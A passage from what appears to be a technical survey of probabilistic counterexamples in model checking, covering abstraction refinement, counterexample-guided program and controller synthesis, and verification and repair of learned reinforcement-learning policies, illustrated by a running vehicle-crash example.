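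Isabelle has verified that abstraction always produces a valid Markov chain or reward model, that monotonic absorption holds for both, and that the infinite sums involved converge. Path abstraction therefore preserves reachability probabilities and expected rewards, provided no transitions connect different target states.

The verified algorithm is still abstract, and Hartmanns and Modderman plan to derive efficient code from it. They have proved only on paper that the definition by paths agrees with the usual definition by single steps, and they leave step limits to future work. The theorems also don't help with choosing A. A poor choice can produce an abstract chain that explains nothing, although the probability will still be correct.

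### Fault trees, causes and short rules

Safety engineers often describe failures with fault trees, which combine events through "and" and "or". Kuntz, Leitner-Fischer and Leue derived such trees from probabilistic counterexamples in 2011. A fault tree for the vehicle could look like this:

```
crash
  or
    reaches the ice  and crashes there     0.20
    reaches the ramp and crashes there     0.15
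```

The tree shows both hazards at a glance but leaves out how long the vehicle waits on the ice. A plain "and" also doesn't record the order of events, which matters if, for example, a failure occurs only when an alarm goes off before a valve closes.

Debbi and others rank the causes in a counterexample by responsibility. The responsibility of an event is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other events one has to remove before this event decides whether the bound fails. In the vehicle example, the ranking depends on what counts as an event. If the events are the two hazards, the ice has responsibility 1, because removing it ends the violation. The ramp has responsibility 0, because only the ice determines whether the bound fails. If the events are single paths, the ramp path and the shortest ice path both have responsibility 1/2, because removing both ends the violation but removing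 either alone does not. An engineer would get useful advice from ranking the hazards but almost none from ranking the paths.

For an MDP, the reader also has to understand the scheduler. Written as a table, it has one row per state, but many rows often follow a common rule. Suppose the vehicle's model also records a fuel level from 0 to 99, and the worst driver goes fast whenever the level is below 20. Asking whether the level is below 20 then replaces a hundred rows. In 2015, Brázdil and others proposed writing violating schedulers as decision trees made of such questions. Leaving out exceptions in states that the system rarely visits makes the tree smaller, but the model checker then has to confirm that the simplified scheduler still breaks the bound.

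Counterfactual explanations, which Kobialka and others studied for MDPs in 2025, describe a change that would have prevented the violation. The vehicle meets the limit of 0.18 if the driver goes fast with probability at most about 0.37, so the explanation is "drive carefully at least 63 percent of the time". This explanation helps only if the designers control the driver, because it doesn't show where to repair the road.

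## Using counterexamples to refine abstractions and synthesize programs

Besides helping engineers, counterexamples can guide other algorithms. Verification tools use them to decide where a simplified model needs more detail, and synthesis tools use them to discard many faulty designs at once.

### Refinement without probabilities

A program with many variables can have too many states to check one by one. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, build a coarse model automatically and refine it only where necessary. The coarse model merges states into groups and allows a step from one group to another if any member of the first can take it. It therefore has every path of the program and usually some extra ones. The loop works as follows:

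1. Check the coarse model. If no path reaches a bad state, the program is safe as well.
2. Otherwise, take a path to a bad state and test whether the program can follow it. If so, the program is faulty.
3. If not, the path is spurious. Split a group so that the path disappears, and return to step 1.

Predicate abstraction uses a list of conditions and groups together states that satisfy the same ones. *Abstraction Refinement with Craig Interpolation and Symbolic Pushdown Systems* describes a version that starts with an empty list, so the first model contains only the program's control flow.

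### When only some of the abstract paths are real

Suppose the vehicle's program also records the tread depth of its tyres in millimetres:

```
module vehicle
  place : [0..4] init 0;   // 0 start, 1 ice, 2 ramp, 3 crash, 4 done
  tread : [0..9] init 8;

  [] place=0            -> 0.5:(place'=1) + 0.3:(place'=2) + 0.2:(place'=4);
  [] place=1 & tread<3  -> 0.5:(place'=1) + 0.2:(place'=3) + 0.3:(place'=4);
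  [] place=1 & tread>=3 -> 0.5:(place'=1) + 0.05:(place'=3) + 0.45:(place'=4);
  [] place=2            -> 0.5:(place'=3) + 0.5:(place'=4);
endmodule
```

A coarse model that ignores the tread can't tell which of the two ice commands applies, so it leaves the choice to a scheduler. The coarse model is then an MDP, even though the program has no choices. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang (2008), in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, adapted the refinement loop to predicate abstraction for probabilistic programs. For the bound of 0.18, such a loop runs like this:

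1. Compute the maximum crash probability in the coarse model. It can only overestimate the true one, so a result of at most 0.18 would prove that the bound holds. Here the worst scheduler picks the command for worn tyres, and the result is 0.35.
2. Collect likely crash paths under this scheduler until their total exceeds the bound. The ramp path (0.15) and the shortest ice path (0.10) are enough.
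3. Test each path against the program. The vehicle can follow the ramp path. The ice path requires a tread below 3, but the tread is always 8, so this path is spurious.
4. Add up the real paths. Their total is 0.15, which does not break the bound.
5. Add the condition "tread < 3" to the list, which removes the spurious path, and start again.

In the refined model, the vehicle crosses the ice on good tyres and crashes there with probability 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10. The total is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.20, still above the bound. The ramp path and the two shortest ice paths have probabilities 0.15, 0.025 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.1875. All three are real paths of the program, so the program violates the bound.

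The first round could not have shown whether the bound holds. If good tyres reduced the crash probability per step on the ice to 0.02 instead of 0.05, the first round would have been the same, but the refined model would give 0.17 and the bound would hold. Without probabilities, a path is either real or spurious, and that determines what the tool does next. With probabilities, the real paths found may have too little probability to refute the bound, and the tool must then decide whether to look for more paths or to refine. In the first round, more paths would not have helped, because all the remaining ones use the command for worn tyres.

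Paths that are each real may also be impossible to combine. Suppose the initial tread is unknown, the ice is dangerous only for worn tyres, and the ramp is dangerous only for new ones. Each crash path is then real for some vehicle, but no vehicle can take both, so their probabilities can't be added.

A solver can use interpolation to find a suitable condition in step 5. It splits the spurious path at some point and looks for a condition that follows from the part before the split and contradicts the part after it. In the tyre example, the steps up to the ice imply "tread ≥ 3", which contradicts the command for worn tyres.

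Some later methods also compute a lower bound and don't test any paths. They separate the choices introduced by the abstraction from the program's own, and resolve the abstraction's choices once to maximize the crash probability and once to minimize it. In the first coarse model, this gives a crash probability between 0.20 and 0.35. The lower value exceeds the safety bound of 0.18, which proves the violation without any refinement. If the safety bound lay between the two values, the tool would split the ice state, where the two ways of resolving the choices give different results.

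### Small MDPs as counterexamples

Chadha and Viswanathan built their refinement framework on the small MDPs described earlier, which can refute some PCTL safety properties that path sets can't. The coarse model simulates the small MDP, so each state of the small MDP has a counterpart in the coarse model that can do at least as much. The small MDP is a real counterexample if the original program also simulates it.

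For the vehicle's first coarse model, the small MDP consists of start, ice, ramp and crash, and uses the command for worn tyres on the ice. Its ice state moves to a crash with probability 0.2, but the program's ice state does so with probability only 0.05, so it can't serve as a counterpart. The start state then has no counterpart either, because a counterpart must reach such an ice state with probability 0.5. The counterexample is therefore spurious. The failure began at the ice, so the ice group is the one to split.

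This test accepts or rejects the counterexample as a whole, so it rejects this one even though the ramp half is real and the program violates the bound. A path-based test can keep the ramp's 0.15 and search for another 0.03 elsewhere.

### Replacing a component by an assumption

Many systems consist of several components that run side by side, and the combined model can have as many states as the product of the components' state counts. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building this model by replacing one component with a small abstract version, called an assumption, which can do everything the component can and possibly more. If the rest of the system meets the requirement with the assumption, it also meets it with the real component.

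Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke automated this for probabilistic systems in 2012. Their method starts with a coarse assumption and refines it whenever the check produces a counterexample that the real component can't reproduce. They use trees with probabilities on the branches as counterexamples, having shown that simpler structures such as single paths are not enough to refute simulation.

Suppose a gritting lorry makes the ice safe but fails to arrive one time in ten. The lorry's full model might have thousands of states for its route, fuel and crew. The method starts by assuming only that the lorry may or may not come. In the worst case it never comes, and the original vehicle crashes with probability 0.35. The real lorry can't be absent every time, so the method refines the assumption to "comes with probability 0.9". The vehicle's crash probability is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.17,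 which satisfies the bound of 0.18. The method reaches this result without combining the vehicle with the lorry's full model.

### Rejecting many designs at once

In program synthesis, an engineer writes a sketch, which is a program with holes, and lists a finite number of options for each hole. The goal is to complete the program by choosing one option per hole. Options can have costs, and constraints can forbid certain combinations. Even without costs, deciding whether some way of filling the holes meets a reachability bound is NP-complete.

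In 2019, Češka and colleagues solved this problem with counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. An SMT solver picks a candidate, with one option for each hole.
2. A model checker tests it. If it meets the requirements, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, an extended version of the MaxSAT loop finds a critical command set.
4. The solver notes which holes occur in this set and excludes every design that fills them in the same way.

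The holes from step 4 and their options form a conflict. Every design with the same options for those holes contains the same critical part, so by monotonicity it also breaks the bound. The search is complete, so if it runs out of candidates, no design meets the requirements.

Suppose the designers of the original vehicle can choose among ten ramps, with crash probabilities of 0.40, 0.42 and so on up to 0.58. They can also put a barrier on the ice that prevents all crashes there, which makes 20 possible designs. The first candidate is the original vehicle, which has no barrier, a ramp with crash probability 0.50 and a total crash probability of 0.35. The states start, ice and crash alone reach 0.20, which exceeds the bound of 0.18. This subsystem involves the barrier hole but not the ramp hole, so the solver rejects all ten designs without a barrier. The next candidate has a barrier. With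 any ramp, its crash probability is at most 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.174, which is within the bound, so the search ends after two checks.

For this purpose, a counterexample should involve few holes, and its number of states doesn't matter. Češka and colleagues therefore changed the MaxSAT loop to minimize only the number of commands that contain holes. They also let it return several counterexamples for one candidate, since each may exclude different designs.

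Upper bounds alone can lead to useless designs. A robot that is allowed to wait forever satisfies any limit on accidents by never moving, so a sketch usually needs a lower bound on success as well. Constructing a conflict for a lower bound takes more care. Suppose a candidate design fails the bound because the vehicle often ends up on a ring road with no exit and rarely arrives. The path to the ring road is not enough to reject other designs, because one of them might add an exit. The counterexample must also include the commands that keep the vehicle on the ring road.

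### Conflicts that involve most of the holes

Češka and colleagues tested the method on three sketches, with requirements that no design could meet, so the search had to reject every design:

| Sketch | Holes | Designs | Average states per design | Speed-up over checking each design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 9 | 260,000 | 5,000 | 23 to 100 times |
| Network intrusion | 26 | 6.8 million | 500 | 5 to 2,200 times |
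| Robot in a grid | 6 | 1,800 | 100,000 | 3 times |

They report that all results took less than three hours on a laptop. Constraints greatly reduced the number of designs for the intrusion sketch, which would otherwise have had 600 billion.

The speed-up depended heavily on the requirement. For network intrusion, it was a factor of 2,200 when the limit was 70 percent of the best achievable value, but only 5 at 90 percent. When the limit is far below the best achievable value, a small part of the model is enough to exceed it, and that part contains few holes. Many conflicts at 70 percent involved only 8 of the 26 holes.

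When the bound is closer to the probability a design achieves, the counterexample has to include more of the model, and pruning fails if the counterexample involves most of the holes. Suppose the vehicle's bound is 0.30 instead of 0.18. Every design without a barrier still violates it, since even the best ramp gives 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32. But the ice alone is no longer enough to exceed the bound, so every counterexample includes the ramp and involves both holes. Each conflict then excludes only the candidate that produced it, and the solver may have to test all ten designs without a barrier before it tries one with a barrier.

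Pruning also worked better when the holes affected one region of the model than when they affected states everywhere. In the grid sketch, the six holes are in only three commands, and the search needed more than 400 checks for 1,800 designs.

### Smaller conflicts from bounds on all designs

Such a search does not use the fact that every available ramp is dangerous. The designers have only ten ramps, but an ordinary critical subsystem must remain a proof for any ramp, so it treats everything outside itself as safe.

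A tool can get information about all designs at once by representing them as a single MDP in which the scheduler picks the options. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) describes a search based on such an MDP. If even the MDP's minimum failure probability exceeds the bound, no design can meet the requirement. If the result is inconclusive, the search splits the designs into smaller families and examines each. A split is often necessary because the scheduler can fill the same hole differently in different states. Such a scheduler corresponds to no real design, much as a spurious path corresponds to no run of the program.

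*Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) uses the MDP to improve the counterexamples. Model checking the MDP gives a lower bound on each state's failure probability that holds for every design in the family. The method then treats a state outside the critical subsystem as failing with this minimum probability, rather than as safe.

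For the vehicle, the minimum is 0.40 at the ramp and 0 at the ice, because a design can include a barrier. The minimum for the whole family is therefore 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, so the MDP alone can't settle whether the designs meet the bound of 0.30. But for a candidate without a barrier, the ice contributes 0.20 and the ramp at least 0.12, whichever ramp it uses. The total of at least 0.32 exceeds the bound, so the conflict contains only the barrier hole and again excludes ten designs at once.

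Finding the smallest conflict would be slow, so the method builds one greedily. It starts with the states reachable without passing through a hole, then adds the holes of further states until the failure probability exceeds the bound. This takes at most one model-checking run per hole, but the order in which holes are added can affect which holes end up in the conflict. If the method added the ramp hole first, it would still need the barrier hole, and the conflict would contain both.

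The full method alternates between splitting families and testing candidates, and gives more time to whichever has recently excluded more designs per second. The table shows times in seconds for the harder of two requirements per model. "Herman" is a protocol that stabilizes a ring of stations by coin flips:

| Model | Designs | Method from 2019 | Splitting families only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
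| Grid | 65,000 | 93 | 540 | 33 |
| Maze | 1 million | 6,069 | 26 | 9 |
| Power management | 43 million | 2,782 | 81 | 76 |
| Pole | 1.3 million | over 2 h | 23 | 6 |
| Herman | 500 | over 2 h | 269 | 29 |

The combination was always fastest, though on power management it gained almost nothing, because it had to split many families before the bounds became tight enough to help. The lower bounds shrank conflicts most on the easier requirement for Pole, from an average of 87 percent of the holes to 16 percent. On the harder requirement for Herman, they reduced the average only from 88 to 87 percent.

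A larger version of Herman lets each station remember one bit and choose its coin's bias based on that bit, which gives 3.1 million designs. Testing them one by one takes more than 27 hours. Splitting families was slower than brute force, taking 47 hours to show that no design met the limit. The combined method needed 13.4 minutes and 14,280 candidates, so each rejected candidate ruled out more than 200 designs on average. The tool PAYNT, also from 2021, makes this kind of synthesis available.

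### Controllers with limited information

So far, schedulers could base their choices on the current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a scheduler has only an observation, which several states can share. For instance, a driver at night may be unable to tell the ice from the ramp. A good policy may therefore have to depend on what happened earlier, and whether any policy meets a given probability bound is undecidable in general.

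One way to make the problem manageable is to look for a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory nodes and specifies an action and the next node for each combination of node and observation. In *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) treat each combination as a hole. A maze with four actions and six observations has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible controllers with one node and 8¹² (about 69 billion) with two.

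Their method therefore adds memory only where it seems useful. It first solves the problem as if the controller could see everything. In the maze, the best move is right in one cell and left in another that looks the same, so the method adds a memory node for that observation. It then finds a similar conflict between up and down and adds a node there. The resulting controller gets out in about 7.2 steps on average, and no amount of extra memory lowers that average.

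Counterexamples played a smaller part here than in the earlier work. On most of the test models, adding them to the family-splitting search didn't help. The exception was a grid with 900 states, where the MDP for the whole family was 15 times larger than the chains of individual controllers. Splitting alone found no acceptable controller in 30 minutes, but the combined method found one in three seconds.

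### Learning a controller from its failure paths

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses path sets to correct a controller. The system must avoid all bad states forever with probability greater than α. The paper proves that if any policy achieves this, some finite-state controller does too. Its method, CPLUS, combines the planner DESPOT with the model checker Storm. DESPOT samples possible futures and recommends an action for any given history, but without a guarantee. Storm can verify a finished controller, because running the controller in the POMDP produces an ordinary Markov chain.

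CPLUS connects them with a version of L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking questions:

1. Ask the planner for its action after various short histories and enter the answers in a table.
2. Merge histories whose answers agree, which turns the table into a controller.
3. Let Storm compute the probability that the controller stays safe. If it exceeds α, return the controller.
4. Otherwise, let Storm list the likeliest failure paths until their total probability exceeds 1 − α.
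5. Go through these paths and look for a point where the planner would have acted differently from the controller. Use the rest of that path to separate histories that step 2 had wrongly merged, and repeat.

In their example, a robot moves across a small grid and sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The robot must stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first cells all look grey, so the first controller has one node and always moves right. It drives off the grid in four moves with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, more than the permitted 0.3. The planner would have turned upwards after three moves. CPLUS adds this difference to the table and produces a four-node controller that counts moves. The robot then reaches the right column as planned with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and can stay safe from there, which meets the requirement.

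Step 5 needs the whole path set. A good policy is allowed to fail occasionally, so it may also follow some of the failure paths. But it can't follow all of them, because it would then fail with probability above 1 − α. If the planner's policy is good enough, it must therefore disagree with the controller on at least one path.

A controller that violates the requirement by failing with probability exactly 1 − α has no finite counterexample of this kind, because no set of its failure paths can have a total probability above 1 − α. This is a small gap in the argument of Chakraborty and colleagues, who state that every violating controller has such a counterexample.

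Any controller that CPLUS returns meets the safety requirement, since Storm has verified it. CPLUS is guaranteed to find one only if the planner follows a policy that needs only finite memory and meets the requirement with a small margin to spare. Otherwise, it may stop without finding one or run forever. DESPOT gives less weight to later failures than to early ones, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure how much this affected each test.

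They compared CPLUS with PAYNT and with Storm's own POMDP solver, with a limit of ten minutes. In the card tasks, a player draws cards from a deck and has to work out which one is missing or duplicated:

| Task | α | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 20 × 20 grids | 0.2 | all solved, 7 s | all solved, 0.01 s | probability 0 |
| Five 20 × 20 grids | 0.5 | none solved | four solved, 0.01 s | probability 0 |
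| Hallway with 50 steps | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | no result | probability 1, 1 s |
| Five cards, one missing | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | no result | probability 0.85, 8 s |
| Five cards, one duplicated | 0.5 | no result | no result | probability 0.51, 93 s |

PAYNT was very fast when a controller with one or two nodes was enough, but usually found nothing when the task required more memory. CPLUS produced much larger controllers, but in each of these tasks one of the other tools did at least as well in less time. Its advantage over Storm's solver is that its results are smaller. For the missing card, Storm explored 919 belief states, each a probability distribution over the possible situations. When CPLUS used Storm's policy in place of DESPOT, it condensed that policy into a verified 47-node controller in 16 seconds.

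The tests provide less evidence about the value of the path sets. On all the grids that CPLUS solved, the first controller passed the check, so CPLUS needed no counterexamples. It used them most in the task with four cards and one duplicate, where it went through nine rounds with DESPOT and 19 with Storm's policy.

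## Debugging and repairing learned policies

A synthesis tool builds a controller to meet a requirement. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead uses rewards to learn a policy by trial and error, and usually stores it as a neural network. The reward can include a penalty for crashes, but it also depends on progress on the task, so a policy that earns a high reward may still crash too often.

If the engineer has an MDP of the environment, a model checker can test the finished policy. Suppose the vehicle's network scores each action and the policy picks the highest-scoring one, which is "fast" in the start state. The Markov chain induced by this policy then has a crash probability of 0.35, above the bound of 0.18, and any counterexample method for Markov chains can find a counterexample in it. The result applies only to this policy, so after further training the engineer has to build and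 check a new chain.

### Building only the states a policy reaches

COOL-MC builds the induced chain without first building the whole MDP. It starts in the initial state, gets an action from the network, and adds only the states to which this action can lead. It repeats this for each new state, then passes the finished chain to Storm. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a blood bank that orders platelets, which expire after about five days.

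The state records the weekday, the pending order and the number of units of each age. On weekdays, the policy orders up to 30 units before the day's demand is known. A network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons learned the policy over 25,000 simulated episodes, in which a shortage was penalized five times as heavily as an expired unit. The table compares the chain with the full model. The last row gives the probability of running out of stock within 200 steps (100 days).

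| | Full MDP | Induced chain |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,684,220 | 5,209 |
| Transitions | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
| Probability of running out | 0.0000000003 (safest policy) | 0.029 (trained policy) |

The trained policy's risk of 2.9 percent is within the 5 percent limit, but it is about 90 million times the risk of the safest policy. Gross could calculate this only because the full MDP was still small enough to solve. For larger models, an engineer would know the trained policy's risk but not the safest policy's.

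To find out what drives the policy's decisions, Gross changed the policy and checked it again. Cutting the network's connections to the inputs for the freshest stock caused the largest increase in the risk of running out. Replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6 hardly changed the risk. In about half of the stockouts, the stock had never fallen below five units beforehand. In the other half it had, but the query also counts dips from which the bank had recovered weeks earlier, so the result doesn't support Gross's conclusion that an operator would have advance warning of those stockouts.

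These experiments test the policy's inputs and actions, but they don't extract the part of the chain that produces the stockouts. For a limit of 2 percent, a path set would be too long to be useful, because demand can take 21 values each day and any particular sequence over a few weeks is extremely unlikely. A critical subsystem would have at most 5,209 states.

### Training inside critical subsystems

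COOL-MC requires a model of the environment. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, build one from the agent's own experience, and let the agent practise in its critical subsystems. The aim is to reduce accidents during learning itself, when the agent discovers dangers only by running into them. Their method works as follows:

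1. The agent explores, while a statistical test tracks how often it reaches an unsafe state. If the evidence suggests that this happens more often than the bound allows, exploration pauses.
2. A program condenses the recorded episodes into a small MDP. It encloses all known unsafe states in boxes, estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies, and merges neighbouring states that behave alike.
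3. An integer program, adapted from the one for critical command sets, finds a small critical subsystem. It favours actions that the agent currently rates highly, since the agent is likely to take them.
4. The program excludes some of the selected transitions and solves the problem again, which yields several different subsystems.
5. The agent trains offline in simulations of these subsystems, which replay recorded transitions, and receives a penalty for every unsafe state. It then resumes exploring.

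The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for each action a in each state s. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)).

α sets the speed of learning, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all actions a′ in s′. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, and a crash gives a reward of −10. The vehicle's agent starts with values of 9 for "fast", 8 for "careful" and 8 for carrying on across the ice. A simulated crash on the ice lowers the value of carrying on to 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 10 = −1. The next simulated trip onto the ice lowers the value of "fast" to 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4, so "careful", at 8, now has the higher value. The agent can still try "fast" occasionally, because offline training never forbids an action.

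Ji and Filieri write that every simulation in a subsystem eventually reaches an unsafe state. For the vehicle, this can be true only if the simulation leaves out the trips that exit the subsystem, so the agent would see a crash on every trip instead of on one in five. That is acceptable for discouraging an action, but the agent doesn't learn how risky the action is.

Ji and Filieri tested their method in four environments. In DiscreteGrid, a robot has to visit two goals in order, and 15 percent of its moves go in a random direction. HybridGrid has the same layout but continuous positions and random step lengths. FrozenLake is a grid of ice with holes, where only a third of moves go as intended. In MarsRover, a vehicle explores a map of a Martian canyon. They used Q-learning as the baseline in the two discrete environments and DQN, its neural-network version, in the other two. In the discrete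 environments only, they also compared their method with LCRL, which adjusts the rewards to encourage behaviour that satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

They report safety rates instead of numbers of violations. The table converts the rates into the share of episodes with a violation:

| Environment | Allowed | Q-learning or DQN | LCRL | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.20 | 0.701 | 0.613 | 0.428 |
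| FrozenLake | 0.35 | 0.661 | 0.599 | 0.557 |
| HybridGrid | 0.20 | 0.452 | not tested | 0.313 |
| MarsRover | 0.20 | 0.319 | not tested | 0.225 |

The paper's abstract claims 40.3 percent fewer violations than ordinary learning, but that figure is the average relative increase in the safety rate. In the same data, violations fell by 29 percent on average, and by 19 percent compared with LCRL. Average violations all remained above the allowed level, although the agent reached the required safety rate sooner than with the other methods. Final rewards were similar, except in MarsRover, where the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.86.

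The condensed models had only 30 to 149 states, and solving an integer program took less than four seconds on average. None of the baselines trains offline on recorded failures, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of critical subsystems from that of extra training on accidents.

### Failure paths as negative examples

In apprenticeship learning, an agent infers a reward that would explain an expert's observed behaviour, then learns a policy for that reward. Experts usually demonstrate only success, so the agent may never learn what to avoid. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) uses path-set counterexamples to provide the missing examples of failure.

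They describe each state s by a list of features f(s) and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = ω · f(s). For any policy, μ denotes the expected discounted total of each feature over a run. The original algorithm, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, chooses the weights ω under which the expert outperforms all policies found so far by the widest margin. Zhou and Li add a second margin, between the safe policies and the failure paths:

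max over ω of min over π, π̃, c of ω · [ k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π̃ − μ_c) ].

Here μ_E belongs to the expert, π and π̃ range over the safe policies found so far, c ranges over the counterexamples, and ω has length at most 1. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between imitation and safety.

Suppose the features are progress and time on the ice, with totals of (8, 1) for the expert, (2, 0) for a cautious policy that hardly moves, and (6, 5) for the failure paths. With k = 1, the best weights point in the direction (6, 1), which slightly rewards time on the ice because the expert spends more time there than the cautious policy. With k = 0.5, the direction is 0.5 × (6, 1) + 0.5 × (−4, −5) = (1, −2), so the inferred reward penalizes time on the ice.

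The algorithm starts with k = 1 and a policy known to be safe. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current reward, and the model checker PRISM checks it against the safety bound. If the policy violates the bound, COMICS produces a counterexample, and the algorithm moves k towards the last value that gave a safe policy, or towards 0 if there is none yet. If the policy is safe, the algorithm stores it and resets k to 1. It stops when a safe policy comes close enough to the expert or when lowering k further would not help, and then returns the best safe policy, which always meets the bound in the model.

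Finding enough paths can take a long time when the bound is high. Zhou and Li suggest using a smaller bound for this step, which yields fewer paths. Those paths no longer prove the violation, but the learner only needs examples of what to avoid.

In a 64-cell grid, the expert's policy entered an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6 percent, but all 10,000 demonstrations happened to avoid the unsafe cells. Ordinary apprenticeship learning produced a policy with a risk of 82.6 percent. Learning with counterexamples produced a policy with a risk of 19.0 percent when the limit was 20 percent, and 4.2 percent when the limit was 5 percent.

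In the cart-pole task, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. Tilting the pole by more than 20 degrees is unsafe if the cart is also well off centre on the same side:

| Policy | Probability of violation | Steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary apprenticeship learning | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| Limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
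| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |

The policy for the 10 percent limit also meets the 30 percent limit, and it balances the pole for longer than the policy the algorithm returned for 30 percent, so the search can miss better policies. In a second task, a car must build up momentum to climb a hill without speeding. A limit of 50 percent added almost no time to the climb, but with a limit of 20 percent the car never reached the top. In both tasks, Zhou and Li measured performance in the simulator but safety only in an MDP built from sampled data, so the safety guarantee holds only for this approximate model.

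### Why a repair must change every critical subsystem

For the original vehicle and the bound of 0.18, repairing the ice is enough. For instance, the engineer can reduce the probability of a crash at each step on the ice from 0.2 to 0.03 and add the difference to the probability of moving to done.

The ice route (0.20) and the ramp route (0.15) each violate the bound of 0.12 alone. A search for a smallest critical subsystem returns only one of them, so a single counterexample doesn't show everything that needs repair. If the search returns the ice route and a repair removes all of that route's risk, the remaining failure probability is 0.15, which is still too high. A successful repair has to change every critical subsystem, because any subsystem it leaves unchanged still exceeds the bound.

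Changing every route may still not be enough. If the engineer reduces the probability of each of two routes to 0.12, neither exceeds the bound alone any more, but their combined probability of 0.24 still does.

There can be far too many critical subsystems to list; in leader election, almost any half of the assignments forms one. But a single model check can show whether a proposed repair misses any of them. The engineer treats every state the repair may change as safe and recomputes the failure probability. If the result exceeds the bound, the unchanged part contains a critical subsystem, so no repair confined to the states treated as safe can succeed. For the bound of 0.12, this test rules out repairing only the ice, where the recomputed probability is 0.15, or only the ramp, where it is 0.20.

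### Repairing the model or the policy

Model repair, which Bartocci and others introduced in 2011, calculates how to change the transition probabilities. It attaches a variable to each probability that the engineer can adjust, derives a formula for the failure probability, and looks for the cheapest change that meets the bound. For the vehicle, let x be the probability moved from crash to done at each step on the ice, and y the same for the ramp. The crash probability is then

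0.35 − x − 0.3y.

Setting x = 0.17 meets the bound of 0.18 without changing the ramp. Minimizing x² + y² instead changes both, with x ≈ 0.156 and y ≈ 0.047. For larger models, the formula and the optimization require a lot of computation. Pathak and others therefore proposed a greedy method in 2015 that repeatedly adjusts individual states, moving probability towards safer successors. Both methods use the chain's failure probabilities and need neither path sets nor critical subsystems.

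Repairing a learned policy can change which actions it chooses, but not how slippery the ice is. Switching from "fast" to "careful" in the start state changes both critical subsystems and reduces the crash probability to 0.08, which satisfies the bound of 0.12. No policy satisfies a bound of 0.05, so the engineer has to improve the roads to meet it.

If the policy is a table, the engineer can change one entry, but in a neural network the same weights determine the actions in many states. The same problem arises in a simple policy that drives fast whenever the fuel level is below a threshold. If the counterexample concerns levels 12 to 14, no threshold changes the action at only those levels.

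*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using controllers that divide the state space into cells, with one action per cell. Its method, ReachECO, computes step by step which regions the system can reach, overestimating them where necessary. If it finds a possible failure, it looks for a safer action at that step. If no action helps, for example because a car is already moving too fast to stop, the method goes back a step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for longer. Finally, a solver combines the changes, because different failures may require different actions in the same cell.

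ReachECO was tested on cruise controllers that must not hit the car in front. It repaired each of five controllers in about two seconds, changing 8 percent of the policy on average, when given the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. Retraining the same controllers on the failures found took 25 seconds and changed 97 percent. ReachECO took 19 seconds when given only the definition of a collision.

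On another task, the controller failed verification even though 1,000 simulated runs revealed no failures. ReachECO changed 39 cells and could then certify the controller. The simulations almost never visited some of these cells, so the cells may represent rare dangers or merely overestimation errors.

ReachECO uses no probabilities. Its evidence consists of regions that the system may reach, and it rejects a controller if there is even one possible route to a collision. This suits requirements that allow no failures, but it would also reject a controller that keeps the crash probability well below 0.18.

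In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model directly writes the weights of a small policy network, given the PRISM program and the requirement. If Storm finds a violation, the language model also receives the computed probability, up to 200 reachable states with the network's actions, and one simulated run. It then edits the weights. The feedback contains no path set or critical subsystem and doesn't mark the states responsible for the violation.

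In all 18 runs on the main tasks, the first network already achieved the best possible probability, so these runs provide no evidence about repair. In six more runs, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. In one of these, the first network met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of all states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised this share to 98.4 percent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored the probability to 1.

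The corrections had fixed thousands of states but introduced a fault on the route that the taxi actually takes. Retraining can do the same, so the engineer has to check the whole induced chain again after every repair. The successful feedback round is weaker evidence because it is the only such repair in 24 runs. The faulty policy also failed on every run, so a single simulated run was certain to reveal the problem. If a vehicle crashes on one trip in five, a single run will end without a crash 80 percent of the time.

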